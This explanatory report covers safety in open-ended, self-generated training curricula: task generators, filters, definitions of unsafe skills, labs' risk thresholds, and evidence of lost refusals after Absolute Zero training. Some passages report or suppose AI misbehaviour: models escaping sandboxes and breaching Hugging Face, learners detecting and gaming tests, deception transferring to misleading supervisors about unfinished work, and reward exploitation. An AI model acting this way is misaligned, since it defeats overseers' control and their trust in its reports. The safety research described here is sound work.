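# Keeping open-ended training loops from teaching unsafe skills

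## How does a training loop that writes its own tasks work?

An open-ended training loop keeps generating new tasks and training a model on them, with no fixed final task. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and receives a numerical reward for the result, and the training process then adjusts the model to make high-reward behaviour more likely. In most reinforcement learning, people choose the tasks, such as playing a game, controlling a simulated robot or solving mathematics problems, and define what counts as success. In an open-ended loop, a program makes those choices. In recent systems that program is often a language model, the kind of model that underlies chatbots.

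A task here includes an instruction, the environment in which the model acts, the reward, and the test of whether the model succeeded. The task generator proposes tasks, the learner is the model that trains on them, and the curriculum is the order and mix of those tasks. Much of the work on language models treats this setup as self-play, where a model trains against or alongside copies of itself. These papers call the generator the "proposer" and the learner the "solver".

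Researchers build such loops partly because human-made tasks run short. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that experts cannot keep writing as many problems as training needs, and that human-written problems may teach little to a model that surpasses people. Another reason, given in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019), is that nobody knows in advance which sequence of exercises leads to a much more advanced ability, so it may be better to let an algorithm explore many sequences at once.

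No person decides what the learner practises, which is a drawback for safety. A loop that runs for days can produce tasks its designers never thought of, and the learner may keep any abilities it gains from them.

### What "open-ended" means

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a system as open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if the things it produces, called artifacts, are both novel and learnable. In a training loop, the artifacts could be the tasks or the successive versions of the learner.

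The observer has a statistical model that predicts future artifacts from past ones. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the error that results when an observer who knows the artifacts up to time $t$ predicts the one at a later time $T$. Novelty is then the condition

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, pick any later artifact, and there is a still later one that is harder to predict. Learnability is the condition

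$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

which means that a longer history makes any given artifact easier to predict.

A system must be both novel and learnable to be open-ended, and each condition excludes some systems that meet the other. A television showing random noise is learnable, since the observer gradually works out the distribution of the noise, but after that it shows nothing new. A television that switches at intervals to an arbitrary, unrelated channel stays novel, but it isn't learnable because the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

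Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who observes it and for how long. Hughes and colleagues discuss AdA, an agent that learns games in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible task variants. To a human observer, its new abilities level off after about a month of training because the richness of the task space and the size of the neural network are limited. The researchers therefore count it as open-ended over one month. They also point out that an artificial system's output could remain learnable to the system itself, if it has a better memory than ours, after human observers can no longer follow it. For that reason, they want human observers to take precedence where safety is at stake.

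The definition has no criterion for benefit or harm. Interestingness enters it only through the observer's choice of error measure. A sequence of increasingly elaborate ways to break into computers could meet both conditions as easily as a sequence of walking gaits.

### POET: obstacle courses that mutate

In the POET algorithm of Wang and colleagues, a small neural network learns to steer a two-legged walker across a two-dimensional obstacle course. A short list of parameters describes each course: the height of stumps, the width of gaps, the height and number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. The walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points for falling. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

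A run starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, and then repeats three operations.

The first is mutation, in which POET makes up to 512 altered copies of courses whose own walkers score 200 or more. It tries a walker on each copy and keeps only the copies on which the score falls between 50 and 300, because a lower score means the course is currently too hard to learn from and a higher one means it is too easy. It gives priority to the copies least like the existing courses. The population has a maximum size (20 in the main experiments), and POET removes the oldest courses when the population exceeds it.

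The second operation is ordinary training, in which every walker practises on its own course. The third is exchange, in which POET tries each walker on the other courses at regular intervals. If a walker beats the one already training on a course, POET replaces that one with a copy of the better walker.

The 50-to-300 window is a crude estimate of how much a task can teach this learner now, which is a narrower sense of learnability than the one above. Nearly every later system has a similar estimate, and most compute it from the learner's success rate.

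Exchanging walkers between courses mattered a great deal. In one run, the walker on the flat course learned to shuffle along in a crouch, which works on flat ground. At iteration 400, that course produced a child course with small stumps, where a copy of the crouching walker kept tripping. Over several hundred iterations, the copy learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, it went back to the flat course and replaced the croucher. With equal further training, the upright gait scored 349 and the crouching gait 309. When Wang and colleagues switched exchange off and trained the croucher alone for 3,000 iterations, it never improved substantially.

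The stumpy course was a stepping stone, a task valuable mainly because later progress can start from it. Nobody would have prescribed jumping over stumps as a way to walk better on flat ground. Such replacements were common. Each of the three main runs made about 19,000 attempts to replace a resident walker, and roughly half succeeded. In three further runs without exchange, POET solved no courses in its hardest difficulty class.

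Wang and colleagues also tested more direct ways to solve POET's courses. Walkers trained from scratch reached best scores of 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rugged ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. They had learned to stand still in front of the first serious obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling. Walkers trained on a planned curriculum, which moved step by step from flat ground toward the target course, often solved the easier targets but failed on the harder ones, even with the same amount of computation as POET.

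These results come from one toy domain and a handful of runs, and a follow-up, *Enhanced POET* (2020), describes the original as still struggling to balance creativity with optimisation. The parameters also have maximum values, so the novelty must eventually run out. But the result about stepping stones matters for safety. If useful practice comes from unexpected places, you can learn only part of what a task will lead to by inspecting it, and a rule that removes tasks may remove the route to abilities people want.

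### PAIRED: the generator as an opponent

POET makes courses blindly and throws most of them away. The alternative is to train the generator too, and the obvious way to do it is to reward the generator whenever the learner does badly. That fails, because the cheapest way to make a learner do badly is to build a maze with no route to the goal. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, fix this with a third agent. Their method, PAIRED, has a generator that builds an environment $\theta$, a protagonist (the learner proper), and an antagonist on the generator's side that attempts the same environment. The generator's reward is the learner's regret, which they estimate as

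$$\text{Regret}^{\theta} = U^{\theta}(\text{antagonist}) - U^{\theta}(\text{protagonist}),$$

where $U^{\theta}$ is the total reward an agent collects in that environment. If the maze has no solution, both agents get nothing and the regret is zero. The generator earns something only by finding mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. Since the agents also score higher for finishing quickly, the most profitable maze tends to be the easiest one that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns it, the generator has to move on to something harder.

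In practice, the estimate uses the antagonist's best attempt and the protagonist's average one. In 40% of trials, protagonists trained this way solved a hand-designed labyrinth that they had never encountered, compared with 10% for those trained against the naive adversary and 0% for those trained on random layouts. On a harder maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimises its worst-case regret if the agents reach an equilibrium, but they note that training with several agents may never reach one, so PAIRED does not guarantee a good curriculum. PAIRED builds the requirement that tasks be solvable into the generator's reward, so no separate check has to enforce it.

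### OMNI-EPIC: tasks as program code

Both POET and PAIRED search a space that people laid out beforehand. Their designers could list every kind of obstacle that might ever appear. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, replace the list of parameters with program code, and let language models write it. One round goes like this:

1. The system picks a random task from its archive, the stored collection of earlier tasks, and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, both solved and failed. A language model takes these as examples and writes a description of a new task in ordinary English.
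2. A language model turns the description into Python code. The code sets up the simulated world, says how it changes from step to step, computes the reward, and decides when an attempt ends. It also contains a separate function that tests for success. If the code fails to compile, the error messages go back to the model, up to five times.
3. A further language-model check compares the new task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and judges whether it is interesting, which covers being novel, surprising, diverse and worthwhile. If the answer is no, the system discards the task and starts again.
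4. A learner trains on the task. It starts from the network that solved the most similar task in the archive.
5. The success test gives its verdict. Solved tasks enter the archive. Unsolved ones go back for changes, such as a simpler world or a different reward, and enter the archive as failures if the learner still cannot solve them after a set number of tries.

The loop uses a separate success test because a reward function has to guide the learner's progress, which makes the function complicated and easier to exploit. The test does not affect how the learner trains, so the learner has less opportunity to exploit it, but its results matched human judgments only 72.7% of the time.

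In these experiments, the learner controlled a simulated R2D2 robot with six possible actions. Each of five short runs began from three task descriptions. In one run, the robot solved 16 tasks and failed 6, and the interest check rejected one. Both successes and failures in the archive influenced later tasks. After the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the generator combined the two into a bridge with both. The robot learned to cross that bridge too, starting from the network that had learned to cross the moving segments. After the robot failed to push a box onto a moving platform, later tasks with platforms did not involve pushing.

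When Faldor and colleagues removed either the archive or the request for interesting tasks, the variety of tasks fell significantly. They measured variety in long runs with no learner and, to save computation, assumed that every generated task had been solved. The runs therefore show what the generator can produce, but give little evidence of what a learner would have learned from it.

The interest check in step 3 is a task filter, meaning any check that admits or rejects a generated task before the learner trains on it. It assesses whether a task is new and worthwhile, so a task could pass and still teach something dangerous. In practice, the tasks are harmless mostly because they involve a toy robot in a single physics simulator, PyBullet. Faldor and colleagues regard that restriction as a limitation to overcome, and suggest that a future version could download, install or modify any simulator,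 or write a new one. Nobody could then specify the limits of what the learner might practise.

### Absolute Zero: one model in both roles

The Absolute Zero system of Zhao and colleagues has no robot. A single language model both writes and solves small programming puzzles. Each puzzle consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out a missing part. For a program that reverses a list, it might have to predict the reversed list (deduction), find a list that reverses to a given one (abduction), or write the program from examples (induction).

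To write a deduction or abduction puzzle, the model gets a few of its earlier puzzles as examples and an instruction to produce something different. It writes a program and an input, then Python runs the program and records the output. The puzzle is valid if the program runs without error, returns something, gives the same output on a second run, and avoids a short blocklist of sensitive packages. For an induction puzzle, the system draws a program from the archive, and the model writes new inputs and a short message about the program. To solve the puzzle later, the model gets half of the input-output pairs and must write a program that also fits the other half. The process can start from one trivial puzzle, a program that returns its input unchanged.

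In its role as learner the model then attempts the valid puzzles, and Python marks the answers. A correct answer earns 1. The reward for having written the puzzle depends on $\bar{r}$, the share of several attempts that succeed:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r}=0 \text{ or } \bar{r}=1,\\ 1-\bar{r} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With eight attempts per puzzle the rewards come out as follows.

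| Successes out of 8 | Success rate | Reward for writing the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 |

The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest puzzles that the learner sometimes solves, and no reward to puzzles it never solves. This differs slightly from the description by Zhao and colleagues, who call it a reward for tasks of moderate difficulty. It trains the generator to write puzzles near the limit of what the learner can do. The reward is also only a proxy for what the designers want, which is how much the learner would improve by training on the puzzle. A puzzle that the learner solves by luck once in eight tries gets the same 0.875 as a puzzle with the same success rate that would teach it a great deal.

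Two bookkeeping details matter for control. A proposal that fails the validity checks is penalized as badly formatted, so the filter's decisions also train the generator. The archive keeps every valid puzzle, whether or not it earned any reward, so a puzzle that was far too easy, or that the model never solved, can still serve as an example for the next generation.

Training in both roles updates the same network, so whatever the model learns by solving puzzles is available when it writes them. This training also made the model better at mathematics that it had never practised in the loop.

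### The proposer-solver systems of 2026

Many of the language-model loops that appeared in 2026 keep this structure. In the general form that *CompassPlay* (2026) describes, a proposer writes a task, a solver attempts it several times, and a checker marks each attempt right or wrong. The proposer's reward is commonly 1 minus the solver's success rate. *CompassPlay* instead bases the reward on where a task moves the solver.

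Other systems change the proposer's resources. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer explores the environment before it writes a task and marks subtasks along the way. The system estimates the success rate from eight attempts and trains the proposer and solver in alternating phases. *Dr. Zero* (2026) gives both roles a search engine and uses no human-written questions. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) gives the proposer a growing library of skills and rewards it only if the task passes a quality check, because a proposer rewarded for difficulty alone often learns to write broken or unsolvable tasks.

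Some evidence suggests that leaving the generator untrained loses much of the loop's benefit, though it might be safer because the generator could not drift. *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels* (2026) trains agents that answer questions by searching. With a frozen generator, the agents made only limited gains and got worse on some questions that require chaining several facts.

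A survey in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) found that most of these loops stay in programming and mathematics, where a machine can check the answer. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tries to go beyond these fields by adding a judge model that trains alongside the proposer and solver. The judge learns from pairs of answers ranked by how the system produced them. For example, the solver's answer ranks above the proposer's. This widens the range of possible tasks, but the standard of success now also changes during training.

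*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) classifies systems by which components the loop supplies or adapts for itself, wholly or in part. It classifies the four systems above as follows.

| System | Reward | Environment | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET | fixed from outside | from the loop | from the loop |
| PAIRED | fixed from outside | from the loop | from the loop |
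| Absolute Zero | from the loop | fixed from outside | from the loop |
| OMNI-EPIC | from the loop | from the loop | from the loop |

Even in the last row, people still decide more than the table shows. Faldor and colleagues chose the simulator, the robot, the prompts and the starting tasks. Designers can still control the process through these fixed parts.

### Where a constraint can act

The loops differ in many ways, but all of them offer the same five places to intervene.

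The generator is the earliest place to constrain the loop, and a constraint there shapes every later task. Designers can limit which tasks the generator can produce, as POET does by capping its parameters, or change what it is rewarded for, as PAIRED does to get solvable mazes. However, it is much harder to tell what a constraint rules out when the generator is a language model that writes code than when it sets a handful of obstacle parameters.

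The next step is admission, where a task filter checks each finished task before the learner trains on it. Examples are POET's score window, OMNI-EPIC's interest check and the trial runs in Absolute Zero. Nearly all the checks described so far exist to make learning work. One exception is Absolute Zero's package blocklist, which protects the Python environment but does not affect which abilities the model acquires. A filter for hazardous content could be added at the same step, but it would judge tasks one at a time and so could miss a hazard that arises only from many tasks combined.

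A designer can restrict the archive separately from the training tasks, because admitting a task for training and keeping it as a parent for later tasks are different decisions. In Absolute Zero, every valid task stays available as an example. A designer could instead let the learner train on a task once and then drop it, or stop the loop from generating new tasks from a whole region of the archive. POET's loop still works when it removes its oldest courses, though it removes them to limit population size.

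During training, a constraint can apply to what the learner does on a task or to the mix of tasks it receives. POET observes some behaviour earlier, since it tries a walker on each new course before admitting the course, but this trial shows only what the learner does before it has practised the task. A task whose description seems harmless may still reward undesirable behaviour, and the learner may pick that behaviour up only after many attempts.

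Finally, designers can test the trained learner, either at the end of a run or on copies saved along the way, and stop the run or withhold the model if it shows an ability above a set level. Dennis and colleagues test their learner in unfamiliar mazes, and Zhao and colleagues test theirs on coding and mathematics benchmarks. Both use tasks from outside the loop, but to measure success rather than to detect dangerous abilities. A test for dangerous abilities would measure them directly, wherever in the curriculum they came from, but only after the learner had acquired them.

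## What counts as an unsafe skill?

To test for dangerous abilities, we need to define them. The word "unsafe" isn't a sufficient definition because people use it for at least four different problems, all of which can arise in a training loop that invents its own tasks.

### Four meanings of "unsafe"

In the narrowest sense, a skill is unsafe if it can damage the machine that runs the task. A generated program might delete files or fill up the memory, which is why Absolute Zero blocks certain software packages. Developers of large models take stronger precautions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training inside sandboxes, which limit what a model's programs can do, and virtual machines, which separate those programs from the underlying computer.

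Harm during training affects people or systems outside the machine running the training. A physical robot can injure someone while it practises, and a software agent with a network connection can attack somebody else's servers. In 2026, an unreleased model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the breach as one of several incidents in which models escaped their sandboxes during testing. These incidents did not happen in open-ended loops, but a loop that gives its learner live internet access runs the same risk. OpenAI concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone, and that frontier models should train without live internet access.

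An unsafe skill stays with the learner after training ends. The learner can acquire it without anyone being harmed, but it can cause harm later if a person uses it or the learner applies it on its own.

The last meaning is lost refusal. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and further training on other tasks may weaken that habit. The model can then start giving out information it already had, about making poisons for example, without learning anything new on the subject.

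Any one of these can happen without the others, so preventing one does not prevent the rest. Suppose a learner practises breaking into simulated servers on a perfectly sealed machine. The training harms neither the machine nor anyone outside it, but the finished learner can break into servers. Even if the training preserves the learner's refusals, the ability is still in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who steals the weights can try to retrain the refusals away. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the developer of the Claude models manages catastrophic risk. For its more severe risk levels, it recommends defences against attackers who hold stolen or modified weights. Conversely, a training loop that never involves computer security can still produce a sorting program that crashes its host, and it can also weaken refusals.

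### A definition that testers can apply

The term "unsafe skill" is best reserved for an ability that could cause serious harm if used. A learner has an unsafe skill if a stated test shows that it has such an ability above a stated level. To apply this definition, testers have to choose a test suite, a way to elicit the learner's best performance, the access the learner gets, a baseline and a threshold.

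Write $s_K(L,e,a)$ for the score of learner $L$ on a test suite $K$, when the testers use the elicitation method $e$ and give it access $a$, meaning tools, network connections and human helpers. Write $b_K(a)$ for the score that the same people and tools reach without the learner. If $E$ is the set of methods the testers try and $\tau_K$ is the threshold, the learner has the unsafe skill when

$$\max_{e\in E}\, s_K(L,e,a)\;-\;b_K(a)\;\geq\;\tau_K .$$

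Each choice can change the verdict. For elicitation, suppose a learner writes a working attack program in 20% of its attempts. With one attempt, it scores 0.2. If testers allow ten independent attempts and can check which ones work, it succeeds at least once with probability $1-0.8^{10}\approx 0.89$. With a baseline of zero and a threshold of 0.5, the same learner counts as safe with one attempt and unsafe with ten. Developers do sometimes test with too little elicitation. Anthropic's (2026) record of changes to its policy reproduces an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or prompting the model to reason step by step. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial underestimates to be low.

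A high score shows that the learner has the skill, but the learner may still have it after a low score, because the maximum covers only the methods that somebody tried. A capable learner could also recognise a test and perform differently on it. Anthropic expects AI systems to become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

The baseline depends on the question. Testers measure how much the learner adds to what attackers can already do by comparing people who have the learner with people who don't. They check whether the loop taught the skill by comparing the learner with a copy saved before the loop began. A language model might already exceed the threshold on its first day in the loop, and a filter on later tasks could not have prevented that.

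The definition of an unsafe skill should include what the model can access, because the same weights can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. At each stage of development, OpenAI judges whether its protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access together. A test that withholds the tools people will later give the learner therefore doesn't measure how dangerous it will be in use.

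Choosing the threshold is the step that takes the most judgment. Axios' *Exclusive: New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports OpenAI's results on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a prepared system. GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Neither score measures whether a model could attack a real bank. OpenAI responded by planning as though every new model might reach "High", the second most serious of its risk levels, which left open what score would count as High.

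### Task, learner or use

The definition above applies to the learner. Another definition could apply to the task, by marking certain tasks as forbidden, or to what happens when people use the trained model.

| What the definition applies to | What people check it against | When they can check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The instruction, environment, reward and success test | Before the learner trains on it |
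| Learner | Its scores on a test suite | On copies saved during the run, and at the end |
| Consequences in use | A forecast of who would do what with the model, and later the record of actual incidents | By estimate before release, by observation afterwards |

Only a definition based on the task lets a loop reject something before any learning happens. As POET's stepping stones showed, though, a task's contents may be a poor guide to what the learner takes from it. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain this by distinguishing the experimenter's ideal objective, the explicit incentives the experimenter builds into the search, and the resulting agents' own incentives. The explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the objective when a search has one fixed goal, but in an open-ended search it is often a guess about what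 will lead to good results. Their main example is biological evolution, where the explicit incentive to survive and reproduce led to human reasoning, among other results, although someone inspecting that incentive alone would have found nothing in it about mathematics or weapons.

People ultimately care about consequences, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accordingly describes cyber risk as the risk that a model enables large, sophisticated attacks, for instance by making them much easier for newcomers or by increasing the damage they do. A training loop can't check a task for this risk while the loop is running, because the outcome depends on future users and on how well their targets defend themselves.

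The three definitions suit different jobs. People can use likely consequences to decide which abilities to test for, and the test to decide whether a learner has one. A rule forbidding certain tasks amounts to a prediction that training on those tasks will raise the test score and training on others won't. Researchers can check that prediction by training learners with and without the forbidden tasks.

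### How developers word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, High and Critical, for each kind of risk it tracks. A press report, *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), quotes the general definitions, under which a High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and a Critical one could "introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This difference matters for a training loop because a learner could pass the High level long before anybody considers deploying it.

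For cyberattacks, the High level involves automation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an internet forum, calls the wording vague and points out that a model could massively help human attackers before it automates anything. It also describes the Critical level as extremely high, but OpenAI has since placed a model at that level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, a model meets the Critical level if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without anyone directing the individual steps.

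OpenAI reached that verdict in stages. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said on August 7 that, based on evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI confirmed the level on September 1 after gathering more evidence. Between those dates, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the early evidence and the Hugging Face breach had made safeguards more urgent at every stage of training. An automated loop would need a rule for cases where a level can't yet be confirmed or ruled out, and the cautious rule is to treat the level as reached. The levels may change, since Axios reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, though the company was still using the Critical rating in November.

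Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Under the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, a system reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy such weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's assessments, reports that Claude Mythos Preview has likely crossed this threshold.

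CB-2 concerns new weapons. It applies when a model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them. Anthropic spells out much of the comparison in footnotes:

- The weapons could cause events at least as bad as COVID-19.
- The team using the model might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top international programmes.
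- Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of a small number of leading specialists, perhaps hundreds in the world.
- "Without the model" means, for example, a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

The fixed year matters when models are tested repeatedly. If testers compared each model with whatever was already available, each small improvement could look negligible, even if together they gave attackers a great deal of help. A loop that compares each saved copy of the learner only with the previous copy has the same problem, which it can avoid by keeping the starting copy as the baseline.

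Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has equivalent "critical capability levels", which describe abilities that could lead to severe harm if the developer takes no countermeasures.

These thresholds describe abilities in words and don't set a passing score. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A team that runs an open-ended loop therefore has to choose its own evaluations and passing scores. The developers' thresholds also concern catastrophes, so a team worried about burglary or fraud will need lower ones.

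### Hard cases

A simulated robot might have to cross a narrow bridge while another robot stands in the way. The reward is for reaching the far side quickly, and the learner finds that shoving the other robot into the water is the fastest method. Shoving isn't mentioned in the task description. It is also hard to call the ability to push unsafe, because a useful robot needs it to open doors and move boxes. The designers should worry that the learner pushes when it could wait or go round. The definition of an unsafe skill doesn't cover this tendency, because a test of best performance shows only what the learner can do. Testers would have to measure separately how often it shoves when a harmless route is open. How much this matters depends on what the learner has access to. In the simulator nobody gets hurt, but the same controller in a heavy warehouse robot could injure people.

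Bluffing in hidden-role games raises a different difficulty. Some players have secret identities and win by misleading the others, so a ban on tasks that reward deception would remove the whole game. But the players have all agreed to be fooled, and a high win rate may come from knowing the game well. The concern is that the skill may transfer, meaning that practice in the game improves performance on other tasks, such as persuading a supervisor that unfinished work is complete. A suitable test would therefore take place outside the game and compare the learner's performance before and after game training. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI, meaning systems that might work against their developers' intentions, combines a moderate capacity for subterfuge with heavy human reliance on the system and extensive access to sensitive assets. A talented bluffer with no access to anything important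 would not meet this threshold, but it would need another assessment before it reviewed code for the next training run.

The ability to find and exploit software flaws is the same whether or not its purpose is defensive. OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber to help security researchers find and fix flaws before attackers do. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that, according to OpenAI, its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, of which 588 were previously unknown. Despite the model's defensive purpose, OpenAI rated it Critical and released it only to a small group of vetted customers. This seems right, since calling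 a skill unsafe need not mean forbidding it, and a developer can instead limit who uses it. A loop's designers could also score the learner separately on locating, repairing and exploiting flaws. If the loop exists to produce good repairs, a rising exploit score would show that the learner is gaining more than the purpose requires.

Learning to open locks in a simulator is usually less dangerous than it sounds. In many virtual worlds, a lock is a single variable in the program, and the learner opens it by finding a key in another room, which teaches planning and exploration. A detailed physical model of pins and springs, with a robot hand that feels resistance, might teach a skill that works on real doors. But locksmiths and hobbyists already have that skill, and the harm is far below Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds. A filter that rejects every task containing "break in" would wrongly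 reject harmless lock tasks, and might still pass an unsafe task described as checking a server's settings.

### Why a fixed list is not enough

All these cases started from an ability that somebody could name. The simplest safety rule is a list of such abilities with a test for each, and its great advantage is that two people who apply it will mostly agree. But the list goes out of date as models gain new abilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which explains the 2026 rewrite of the company's policy, says that language models were essentially chat interfaces when the company wrote the first version in 2023. They have since learned to browse the web, run code and take long sequences of actions, and each new capability brought new risks.

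An open-ended loop makes it harder to list unsafe skills in advance because it is designed to keep producing new things. A list written before the run is like the observer's fixed knowledge in Hughes and colleagues' novelty condition, so it will probably miss some of what the loop produces, though some of those things may be harmless.

A general criterion avoids the need to name every danger in advance. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the safety of open-ended agents, propose one based on expected harm. If $h(A_{t'})$ is the harm from an artifact produced at time $t'$, and $M_t$ is what the observer can predict at an earlier time $t$, the estimated risk is

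$$R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}\left[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t\right],$$

and the artifact counts as acceptably safe if this is no greater than a limit $\epsilon$. A certificate of safety fails, on their account, when one artifact is within the limit and a later one, $A_{t^*}$, exceeds it.

As they write the condition, however, the observer estimates both risks at time $t$. An ability that nobody foresees has a low estimated risk at that time, so it doesn't meet the condition for failure, however harmful it proves. To capture surprises, the observer has to estimate again with later knowledge:

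$$R_t(A_{t^*}) \leq \epsilon < R_{t^*}(A_{t^*}).$$

This is a reason to repeat the assessment throughout a run. Specifying $h$ remains the harder problem, because $h$ has to assign an amount of harm to things nobody has yet imagined. That makes this definition less precise than a list of unsafe skills.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how much room for judgment a general criterion leaves. One way to meet it is for the company to observe or expect AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In the policy's example, a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective computing scale, so a year at twice the rate would bring a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9). Anthropic had already reworded an earlier version because readers could take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity instead of the rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging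 Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic stated in a November 2026 financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A safety document for its newest model, dated one day earlier, reported with some uncertainty that this model had not met it. Both statements can be true because the first concerns the company's rate of progress and the second concerns a single model. But a training loop that had to accept or reject a saved copy of its learner could not use the first statement to decide.

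Smaller wording changes cause similar trouble. CB-2 used to refer to help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The 2026 wording refers to substituting for world-leading specialists. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic regards the new wording as a clarification, not a change of substance. A tester who had only the old wording could reasonably have drawn the line elsewhere.

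OpenAI combines a list with a general criterion. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Known dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, go into tracked categories, while less well understood ones go into research categories. Requiring dangers to be measurable keeps the list testable, but it suits open-ended loops poorly because an ability nobody anticipated has no test when it first appears. If the task generator moves into an area that no test suite covers, the designers should not treat the learner's missing score as a score below the threshold.

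## Have self-generated curricula made models less safe?

Several models refused fewer harmful requests after training on tasks from a generator. The tests mostly measure this drop in refusals and provide little evidence about new dangerous abilities. They also don't show whether the self-generated tasks caused the drop or whether any further training would have done the same.

### Absolute Zero before and after training

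Most of the direct evidence comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They compared each of four published Absolute Zero models, which had learned by writing and solving their own programming puzzles, with the Qwen2.5 model it started from. They gave both versions the same harmful requests and had other language models judge the replies.

The researchers tested the models on 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, 300 from HEx-PHI and about 21,300 from SALAD-Bench. They entered the HarmBench requests without any trick to get round refusals. They also tested the "Coder" models, which specialise in programming, on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests to write malicious software. The table gives the percentage of safe replies, or of refusals for RedCode-Gen, before and after training.

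| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Scores dropped in all 14 comparisons. Some of the drops are small, such as 4.5 points on HarmBench, which is 18 replies out of 400. SALAD-Bench has so many questions that the choice of questions can't explain its drops of 5.7 to 9.4 points. But the table has only one trained model for each starting model, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

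The most dramatic result is on RedCode-Gen, where the smaller Coder model refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and one afterwards. This is also the clearest evidence of lost refusals, because a reply counts as a refusal only if the model declines and writes no code, not even irrelevant code.

The HEx-PHI results are harder to interpret. The judge scores each reply from 1 to 5, and Shao and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe only if it scored 5, meaning it completely fulfilled the request. A model that tried to help with a harmful request but answered badly would therefore count as safe, and would then count as unsafe if training made it better at following instructions. Absolute Zero training does improve general ability, so some of the decline in measured safety may reflect greater competence rather than greater willingness to help with harmful requests.

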